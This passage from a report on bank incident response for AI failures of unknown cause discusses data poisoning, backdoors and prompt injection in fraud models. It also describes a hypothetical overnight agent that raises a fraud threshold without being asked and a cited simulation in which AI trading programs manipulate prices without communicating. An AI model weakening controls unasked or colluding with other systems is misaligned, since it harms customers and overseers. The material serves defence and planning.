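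This route has the weakest precedent. CrowdStrike's chief executive announced on the day of the 2024 outage that it was not a cyberattack, so the public learned the main diagnosis quickly. Customers' machines were hard to repair, but their owners knew what was wrong with them. During the PHP emergency, fear of an attack changed how organisations behaved, but they were protecting websites, not withdrawing deposits. Neither case shows what bank customers would do if an AI system failed for days and nobody could explain why.

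### Reasons to think the danger is smaller

Some participants in the October workshop did not accept the warnings. They pointed out that Canadian firms have developed their own trading models, which makes them less likely to buy and sell in unison. OSFI also records the view that existing controls and technical limits reduce such herding.

Diversity reduces the chance that one flaw affects every firm, but this argument concerns trading and is weaker for systems that come from suppliers. Those systems now make up more than half of high-materiality systems in the UK survey. Even in 2024, the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms reported. Different models can also run on the same cloud service. The CrowdStrike outage stopped firms with different business software because they shared one security product.

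A second reply is that AI agents have little freedom to act. Only 2% of firms completing the full 2026 survey, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of three sensitive tasks: executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also considers that the use of agents in systemically important functions is limited.

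These are good reasons to doubt that agents will soon cause a financial crisis on their own, but they are less relevant to a fraud model that has no autonomy and scores millions of payments. Also, 46% of firms had agents that could act within predefined rules. The hypothetical bank's overnight agent would be in this group if the bank had limited how far it could move the threshold. Even within those limits, the agent could weaken a fraud control without being asked.

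Agents that each work as intended may also cause problems together. The Financial Policy Committee is concerned that agents responding to similar information could amplify market movements. The same Chinese article describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating. An investigator might suspect a conspiracy, even though each firm would find its own program working normally. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, are studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

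Some planned safeguards would make diagnosis easier. Business Quarter notes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Canadian participants recommended giving each agent its own digital identity. At the hypothetical bank, this would let investigators tell the agent's changes from an engineer's, unless an intruder had stolen the agent's credentials. The participants also suggested that an agent and its supervising agent use different underlying models, so that a single flaw is less likely to affect both.

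Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs that financial firms rated roughly 70% of AI workloads as low-materiality, or relatively unimportant, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A fault in a tool that drafts internal emails, for example, is unlikely to cause a bank run. But each firm rates a system by how much it thinks the system matters to its own business. A tool that is minor for each of 200 firms could still cause widespread trouble if an attacker used it to enter all of them.

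The third reply is that firms already have suitable rules. GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, asked the FSB to make clear that firms can use their existing frameworks for model risk, cybersecurity and suppliers. This request is reasonable because access logs, change approvals and backup plans are useful whatever caused a problem, and a separate set of AI rules could leave staff unsure which to follow.

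Existing frameworks often divide the work before anyone knows what caused a problem. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the 12 practices that the FSB proposed in June, which put performance management and cyber risk in separate groups. A firm could therefore send a rise in missed fraud to the model team, which looks for drift, without telling the security team. Firms can solve this without new regulation if they arrange for the two teams to share evidence.

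OSFI's final report warns that firms' continuity plans may not cover specific failures of AI systems, and that recent outages exposed a gap between firms' written plans and their readiness in practice. In the UK, supervisors can oversee the resilience of suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. Wraight reports that the Treasury has designated four cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The list does not include specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although UK Finance notes that the Bank of England also expects other important technology suppliers to be resilient.

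### Comparing signals across firms

The best argument for sharing evidence is that some problems are visible only when several organisations combine their records, as with the attacks on Minnesota's water utilities. A bank with 100 frauds a month cannot rule out chance when its miss rate rises from 5% to 9%. If ten such banks see the same rise and pool their figures, they have as much evidence as one bank with 1,000 frauds a month. Pooling would particularly help smaller firms, which often depend more heavily on outside suppliers, according to OSFI's final report.

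Comparing firms' reports can also help locate the cause. Suppose 40 banks have similar fraud-detection systems, half using a language model from supplier A and half using other models. In May, nine banks report an unexplained rise in missed fraud, and eight of them are customers of A. If the supplier had nothing to do with it, at least eight of the nine would be A's customers only about 1% of the time. A split of five to four would suggest that fraud had changed everywhere or that criminals were attacking banks regardless of supplier.

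The lopsided split would give the banks a reason to question A together before retraining nine separate systems, and A can run checks that its customers cannot. But the split would not prove that A was responsible. A's customers might all be small banks or serve the same region, so investigators should compare them with similar banks that use other models. The split also would not show whether A had released a bad update or an attacker had poisoned A's model.

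Sharing information between institutions would help even if the supplier were innocent. OSFI notes that each institution often sees only part of a criminal network. For example, a thief might send money from nine banks to the same few accounts, with each bank seeing only one or two of the payments.

Canadian participants said that competition and privacy rules limit what firms can share, and that existing channels can be slow because someone must first remove identifying details. Attackers may strike more institutions in the meantime. Monthly rates of missed fraud for each supplier and model version would contain no customer records, so they should be easier to share than payment details. Banks might still worry that criminals or competitors would learn which banks missed the most fraud.

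At the October workshop, OSFI and the other hosts asked participants what would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks. Only 4% chose mandatory incident reporting, while 52% chose legislation covering AI suppliers. Participants could select two of the five options, so the low figure suggests that they thought other measures would help more, not that 96% opposed mandatory reporting.

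An early warning can also do harm. If one bank tells the others it suspects a poisoned supplier, they may all disconnect at once and cause the disruption they hoped to avoid. If the warning leaks, customers may withdraw money before anyone has checked it. Firms could reduce these risks by sharing measurements first and stating how confident they are in any explanation. Those measurements would have to include drops in performance that firms believe are harmless, since some may be misdiagnosed attacks.

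Part of the necessary organisation already exists. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England launched a forum in July for sharing information about advanced AI. The forum's members include financial institutions, regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. It deals with cybersecurity threats and the use of AI in defence, so a bank that attributed a problem to drift might not think to raise it there. The AI consortium is separately working with an industry group to make AI supply chains more transparent, which could help firms discover that two apparently unrelated products use the same model.

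Exercises could show whether such arrangements work. In October, an industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider, and authorities planned a December exercise on simultaneous incidents involving advanced AI. The Bank will also include an advanced AI scenario in its 2027 operational resilience stress test. Organisers could give each firm part of the evidence, withhold the cause, and compare how often the firms reach the right diagnosis separately and together.

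## Incident response while the cause is unknown

A bank will often have to act before it knows why its model got worse. The usual remedies for a fault conflict with those for an attack, so the safest first steps are ones that make sense in either case.

### Remedies that conflict

Suppose the hypothetical bank treats its rise in missed fraud, from 5% to 9%, as drift and retrains the scoring model on recent payments. Retraining helps if the cause is drift, but if the cause is poisoning, the model also learns from the gang's mislabelled payments.

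Poisoned records can also stay in use for months. If each training set covers the previous three months, a poisoned batch from April affects the models that the bank trains in May, June and July. A lower miss rate in those months wouldn't prove that the data are clean, because the gang might be waiting.

The usual response to an attack is to isolate the affected system, preserve evidence and replace credentials. If the cause is a fault, these steps can waste money and delay the repair. If an engineer mistyped the threshold, cancelling that engineer's login locks out the person most likely to recognise the mistake. New credentials can also break the connections between the scoring model, the payment feed and the supplier's service, which creates new faults for investigators to explain.

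Neither remedy deals with an unintended action by the bank's overnight agent. If staff reset a threshold that the agent raised, the agent may raise it again that night, so the bank has to pause the agent and then change its goal or its permissions.

### Steps that suit either cause

Saving a copy of the system is useful whatever the cause, and it should come before any repair. The table lists what the bank would need to keep.

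| Record | What it helps to separate | How the bank could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the scoring model, its threshold and its rules | A changed model from changed payments | Retraining and the agent's nightly edits overwrite old versions |
| Training payments, with who labelled each one and when | Poisoning from honest labelling errors | Staff correct labels as complaints arrive |
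| Access logs and the agent's record of its actions | An intruder from an engineer or the agent | The logging system deletes old entries |
| The language model's instructions, inputs and raw answers, with the supplier's version name | Prompt injection from a silent update | The supplier retires the version, and a rerun may give different answers |

The copies should be stored where neither the agent nor anyone using an engineer's everyday login can alter them, along with a hash of each file and a note of who copied it. NIST's incident response guide recommends that firms preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data. Deleting data suspected of being poisoned before copying it would destroy the best evidence of who supplied it.

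The bank cannot save a copy of a language model that it rents, and a copy of logs that an intruder has already edited will contain the edits. Restarting a machine may erase evidence held only in its memory.

Returning to a trusted earlier version can undo a faulty update, a changed threshold or recent poisoning. It does not fix drift, because the old model was not trained on the new pattern of fraud either. It also fails if the attacker planted a backdoor before the bank saved that version. NIST's guide tells firms to check the integrity of backups before restoring from them, but a matching hash would not reveal such a backdoor.

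A simpler fallback is to have staff read the files on stopped payments in place of the suspect language model. At 10,000 files a month and five minutes each, this takes about 28 hours of work a day, or four people, which is manageable for a week or two. Replacing the scoring model is harder because it judges every payment. The bank could use a fixed rule, such as holding any large transfer to a new payee, but this would stop many honest payments, and thieves would soon learn to send smaller amounts.

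Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave changes unfinished. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 research paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), includes completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. If the bank's agent had changed the threshold but not yet the matching rules, for example, staff would need to finish or reverse the change.

### When to contain before diagnosis

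Let C be the cost of containment that turns out to be needless because the cause was a fault. Let L be the extra loss if the bank treats an attack as a fault. If p is the probability of an attack, containing now has an expected cost of (1 − p)C from needless disruption, and carrying on has an expected cost of pL from a missed attack. Containing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + L).

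Suppose the bank responds by returning to its March scoring model and having staff read the files on stopped payments. Doing this unnecessarily would cost £0.2m, mostly through delayed payments. Missing an attack would cost an extra £3m, mostly through large thefts that the gang has not yet attempted. The threshold is then 0.2/3.2, or 6.25%.

An alarm with the linked-accounts sign has a 14% chance of coming from an attack, so a fault is six times as likely. The bank should still contain, because a missed attack costs 15 times as much as a needless containment. Its expected cost is about £0.17m if it contains and £0.42m if it doesn't.

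The 14% figure depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of alarms come from attacks. If only 0.5% did, the same sign would mean a 3.9% chance of an attack, and the bank should carry on. The decision changes when attacks cause about 0.8% of alarms, and few banks could say with confidence whether their own rate is above or below that.

The rule also assumes that containment prevents all of L. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 11.8%, which 14% still exceeds. If it would prevent only a third, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and the bank should look for a better form of containment. Containment could easily be that ineffective if the March model already contained the backdoor.

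Another assumption is that only average costs matter. A bank should give extra weight to a loss that could ruin it or its customers. It should also count harm to other people, such as a customer whose rent payment arrives late. The duration of a disruption is a poor measure of these losses and harms on its own. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery* (2025) reports that the most mature firms also consider the value and volume affected when they set their tolerance for disruption.

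Finally, the formula compares acting now with not acting at all, but the bank can often investigate further first. Suppose it can check for an unexplained login, the other warning sign in the earlier example. If it finds one, the chance of an attack rises to 57% and the bank goes ahead with containment. If it finds none, the chance falls to 3.5% and the bank carries on. Leaving aside losses during the wait, this plan has an expected cost of £0.10m, compared with £0.17m for containing at once. Waiting is therefore better unless an attack in progress would cost more than about £0.6m before the check is complete. An attack probably wouldn't cost that much during a one-hour check, but it might during an overnight one, because thieves can empty accounts quickly through instant transfers.

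Containment also involves several separate choices. Each step has its own cost and threshold, as these invented figures illustrate. The third column gives only the loss that each step would prevent beyond what the steps above it prevent.

| Step | Cost if needless | Further loss prevented in an attack | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | £1,000 | £0.2m | 0.5% |
| Pause retraining and the agent | £5,000 | £0.5m | 1% |
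| Return to the March model and read files by hand | £0.2m | £3m | 6.25% |
| Stop all instant transfers | £2m | £4m | 33% |

An alarm alone has a 2% chance of being an attack, which is enough to justify the first two steps. The linked-accounts sign justifies the third. Stopping all instant transfers would need much stronger evidence, such as both warning signs together. Some members of the AI consortium run by the Bank of England and the FCA raised a similar concern in February, asking whether a kill switch could shut off a faulty system but also impede payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England. They suggested predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses. A bank that decides in advance how much evidence each step requires won't have to argue about it during an incident.

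Some steps help with other problems as well as attacks, so the relevant probability is the chance that at least one of those problems is occurring. Pausing the agent helps whether an intruder is using its credentials or the agent is weakening the fraud controls without being asked. If each has a 0.7% chance, neither reaches the 1% threshold alone, but their combined chance of about 1.4% does.

### The AI consortium's four steps

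One of the consortium's workshops studied how far traditional risk controls still apply to novel AI systems. It tested six themes and noticed similarities in how the systems failed. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the June 2026 meeting, the workshop then proposed four steps for when a system's outputs no longer match expectations:

1. Identify what type of failure has occurred.
2. Detect, from observable signals, how the failure shows up in practice.
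3. Identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it.
4. Use predefined controls to contain it.

This is a proposal from the consortium's members, whose views do not indicate future policy, according to the minutes. The consortium planned to combine the findings from its workshops in a final publication later in 2026, but the publication does not seem to have appeared by early December.

The proposal's main strength is the idea of minimum evidence. A full investigation might take weeks, but the bank needs only enough evidence to choose between remedies. It can decide whether to train on payments from the linked accounts without knowing which gang opened them. The workshop also extended its approach beyond the underlying model to components such as prompts and retrieved documents, which is sensible because any of these could cause the bank's language model to fail.

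The order of the steps is harder to follow literally. If "type of failure" means drift or poisoning, the first step requires the diagnosis that the third step is meant to support. It makes more sense for the first step to name the visible failure, here a rise in missed fraud, and leave the cause open. Containment comes last in the list, but the bank may need to contain the incident before it has even the minimum evidence.

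### The fraud example over 24 hours

Suppose the alarm goes off at 9:00 on a Monday. The schedule below applies the four steps, but moves containment forward.

| Time | Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | Name the failure | Fraud team and an incident lead | Check that the rise is too large to be chance, record it as "more missed fraud, cause unknown", and call in the model and security teams |
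| 10:00–11:00 | Preserve evidence | Engineers | Copy the records, then pause retraining and the overnight agent |
| 11:00–15:00 | Detect how it shows up | Model, fraud and supplier teams | Sort the missed frauds by payment type, payee and the component that let them through, check the data feeds, and ask the supplier what it has changed since March |
| 15:00–16:00 | Contain | Incident lead and payments team | Compare the chance of an attack with the threshold for each step |
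| 16:00–6:00 | Gather minimum evidence | Model and security teams | Run the swap test and the reference set, review logins and settings, and check who labelled the linked accounts' payments |
| 6:00–9:00 | Decide on a remedy | Incident lead, with legal and compliance staff | Choose what to repair, what to keep contained and what to report |

The incident lead needs authority over both the model team and the security team. Otherwise, the model team could start retraining while the security team is still copying the data. The first two steps should not require a formally declared security incident, since the evidence to declare one may not exist yet.

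At 15:00, the fraud team finds that most of the missed money went to a small group of linked accounts. The chance of an attack is now 14%. Gathering the login records will take until the next morning, and an attack could cost more than £0.6m overnight. The bank therefore returns to its March model and has staff read the files on stopped payments. It leaves instant transfers running.

By 6:00 on Tuesday, the security team has found no unexplained logins. Under the earlier assumptions, this lowers the chance of an attack to 3.5%, below the threshold for the costly steps. However, poisoning through customer accounts leaves no such login, so even at 3.5% the bank should check the labels before it retrains.

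Suppose the swap test shows that the March and May models both miss 9% of the fraud in May's payments. Then going back to the March model hasn't helped, and the bank can restore the May version. But the result fits drift, evasion and an old backdoor equally well, so the bank still doesn't know whether the recent payments are safe to train on.

The bank could train two new models, one on all recent payments and one without those from the linked accounts, and test both on confirmed frauds that neither was trained on. If they do equally well, the bank loses little by using the second model. If the second does much worse, the payments from those accounts may contain real information about new fraud, and staff should check their labels by hand before using them. This test requires one extra round of training, and it protects the bank only from accounts it already suspects.

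If the swap test had pointed to the model instead, and a threshold had moved, investigators would have checked the settings log to learn whether an engineer, the agent or an intruder moved it. If the fault had been only in the new model's weights, they would have mainly suspected April's training data and kept the March version in service for longer.

### What existing playbooks cover

No widely used playbook covers the whole period before the cause is known, though several cover parts of it. NIST's guide is strong on preserving evidence but gives less help with a drop in accuracy that nobody has yet identified as a security issue.

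The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is more useful in the first few hours because it lists both hostile and ordinary explanations for the same drift signal. A team that starts from that list is less likely to settle on the first plausible cause. The AI cybersecurity playbook that CISA published in 2025 mainly covers how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents with the agency and one another. It would help the bank decide what to share once it suspected an attack, but it wouldn't help the bank decide whether to suspect one.

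On 19 November 2026, UK regulators published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), the practices are non-binding and focus on finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers use them. The regulators want continuous monitoring for misconfigurations and other gaps, starting with externally facing systems. They also encourage "hot patching", which installs fixes automatically without interrupting service.

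Faster patching makes a break-in less likely, but it can make diagnosis harder. Each automatic fix is another change that investigators have to rule out, and a patch that arrives before they copy the system may remove traces of the attacker. The bank could patch quickly and still preserve evidence by logging every patch and saving a copy of the system before each one. Patching does nothing about poisoned training data. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 64% of respondents said that frontier AI had increased management attention most for vulnerability management and patching, so other defences may be getting less attention.

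The regulators also warn in the practices that advanced AI can give different results when it repeats the same assessment. A bank that uses an AI agent to investigate an unexplained fall in performance should therefore run the investigation more than once and check the evidence behind each answer. The regulators also want human oversight that is "capable of changing outcomes". In the fraud example, somebody on duty at 3:00 must have the authority and the technical access to stop the model.

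The regulators issued draft guidance on cyber resilience the same day. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, writes that it clarifies how existing rules apply and adds no new ones. The regulators' October 2025 practices are more relevant to the bank's problem because they deal with response and recovery. In a joint statement on frontier AI, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury tell firms to read and consider these practices.

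Model risk rules focus instead on whether a model works as intended. US banking agencies revised their model risk guidance in 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI. At a US bank, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the rented language model or the overnight agent, although any of the three could have caused the 9%. A bank can still apply the same practices to all three.

In the UK, members of the AI consortium noted that firms often class generative AI as high-risk under the existing UK principles for model risk, which may leave them little room to match controls to the actual danger. They suggested managing risk across the whole system and testing its parts both separately and together, since someone can update one part without the others. They also suggested separate playbooks for developers and deployers. The hypothetical bank would need both, because it builds its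 scoring model and rents its language model.

### Reporting an incident without a diagnosis

Most reporting duties depend on an incident's effects, not on whether somebody intended it. A bank therefore doesn't have to determine the cause before it files a report, and it shouldn't delay the report to do so.

New UK rules for reporting operational incidents start on 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). The accompanying guidance, the FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), defines an operational incident as one or more linked events that disrupt a firm's operations and, as a result, disrupt a service to someone outside the firm or affect that person's data. A firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes the incident poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, damage to the safety and soundness of firms, or harm to the stability or integrity of markets.

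The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, uses the same definition. Its *SS1/26* (2026) lists cyberattacks alongside failed updates, failed processes and power cuts as examples of incidents that firms may need to report. The PRA accepts that firms must judge the impact from the information available at the time.

Even so, the cause can affect whether an event meets the definition. The PRA's factors include customer data becoming inaccurate or a data source becoming untrustworthy. Poisoned payment labels might qualify, as might large-scale accidental labelling errors. Drift leaves the records accurate, so it would probably have to disrupt a service before it counted. Whatever the cause, 40 extra missed frauds a month may be too few to meet the reporting thresholds, although the bank should consider the harm to each customer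 and how fast the losses are growing.

Containment could be easier to classify than the original problem. The FCA's examples of reportable incidents include a software change that stops customers making purchases and affects more than a quarter of a payment provider's transactions. If the bank stopped all instant transfers, it could cause a reportable disruption while responding to a problem that was not reportable. The FCA exempts planned interruptions that go to plan, but that exemption would be hard to apply to an emergency shutdown.

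Firms should report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets a threshold. Payment service providers have four hours from first detecting the incident, so a bank that handles payments should prepare for the shorter deadline. The FCA prioritises early awareness over complete information so that firms do not delay reports while they look for the root cause, according to A-Team Insight.

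The first report should describe what customers experienced, when it began, how many people it affected and what the firm has done to contain it. The bank could write that it is investigating both a fault and an attack as possible causes. The standard form allows an "indicative or confirmed root cause", and neither of its incident types, disruption and data loss, implies malice. The form also separates a "resolved" incident, whose immediate impact is over, from a "closed" one, where the firm has also fixed the underlying weaknesses. A bank that gets its miss rate back to 5% without checking the training data might call the incident resolved but would have little basis for calling it closed.

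Large and important firms, including banks, file initial, intermediate and final reports. According to PillarIQ's *SS1/26*, an unofficial commentary, a newly discovered root cause is a reason to file an intermediate update, and the final report is normally due within 30 working days of resolution. Staged reporting suits an incident that first looks like drift and later turns out to be poisoning.

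About 90% of firms will file only one short form, according to Morgan Lewis' *Looking ahead UK FCA new operational incident and third party reporting rules* (2026), and the FCA does not require them to update it. If one of these firms reports an attack as a fault and later discovers the mistake, the regulator's records may still list a fault. The records will also leave out backdoors that firms find before anyone uses them, because near misses fall outside the reporting process. However, the FCA asks firms to consider whether their general duty of openness requires them to report a near miss in another way.

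The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, also covers both faults and attacks, but its reporting rules treat them differently. An incident that affects critical services counts as "major" if it involves successful malicious access that could lead to data losses. Otherwise, it must pass at least two other tests, such as the number of clients affected or the length of the disruption. A stolen login could therefore make an incident reportable when an engineer's mistake with the same effect would not.

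The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider has to establish a likely link between the system and the harm, but does not have to establish why the system failed. The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the hypothetical bank's system would probably fall outside this duty. The supplier of its language model might have its own duty, because developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents.

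The AI Act also protects evidence. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a suspect model could be such a change.

In the US, a rule that the banking agencies adopted in 2021 requires banks to notify their main federal regulator of computer-security incidents that materially disrupt their business, or are reasonably likely to. These incidents don't have to involve wrongdoing and can include a failed system upgrade. Banks must separately file suspicious activity reports on suspected crimes above certain amounts. The missed frauds may require such reports even if the model got worse through ordinary drift, because thieves still took the money.

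| Duty | Does malice matter? | First deadline | What to file if the cause is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK incident rules, from March 2027 | No | 24 hours after deciding that the incident meets a threshold, or 4 hours after detection for payment providers | The effects, the response so far and any indicative cause |
| DORA | Partly | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it | An initial notice, with the root cause left for the final report |
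| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Usually 15 days after learning of the incident | An incomplete first report, if necessary |
| US bank notification rule | No | 36 hours after deciding that the incident qualifies | A simple notice of what the bank knows |
| US suspicious activity report | Yes | Usually 30 days after detecting the suspicious facts | The suspicious payments, even if the model's failure remains unexplained |
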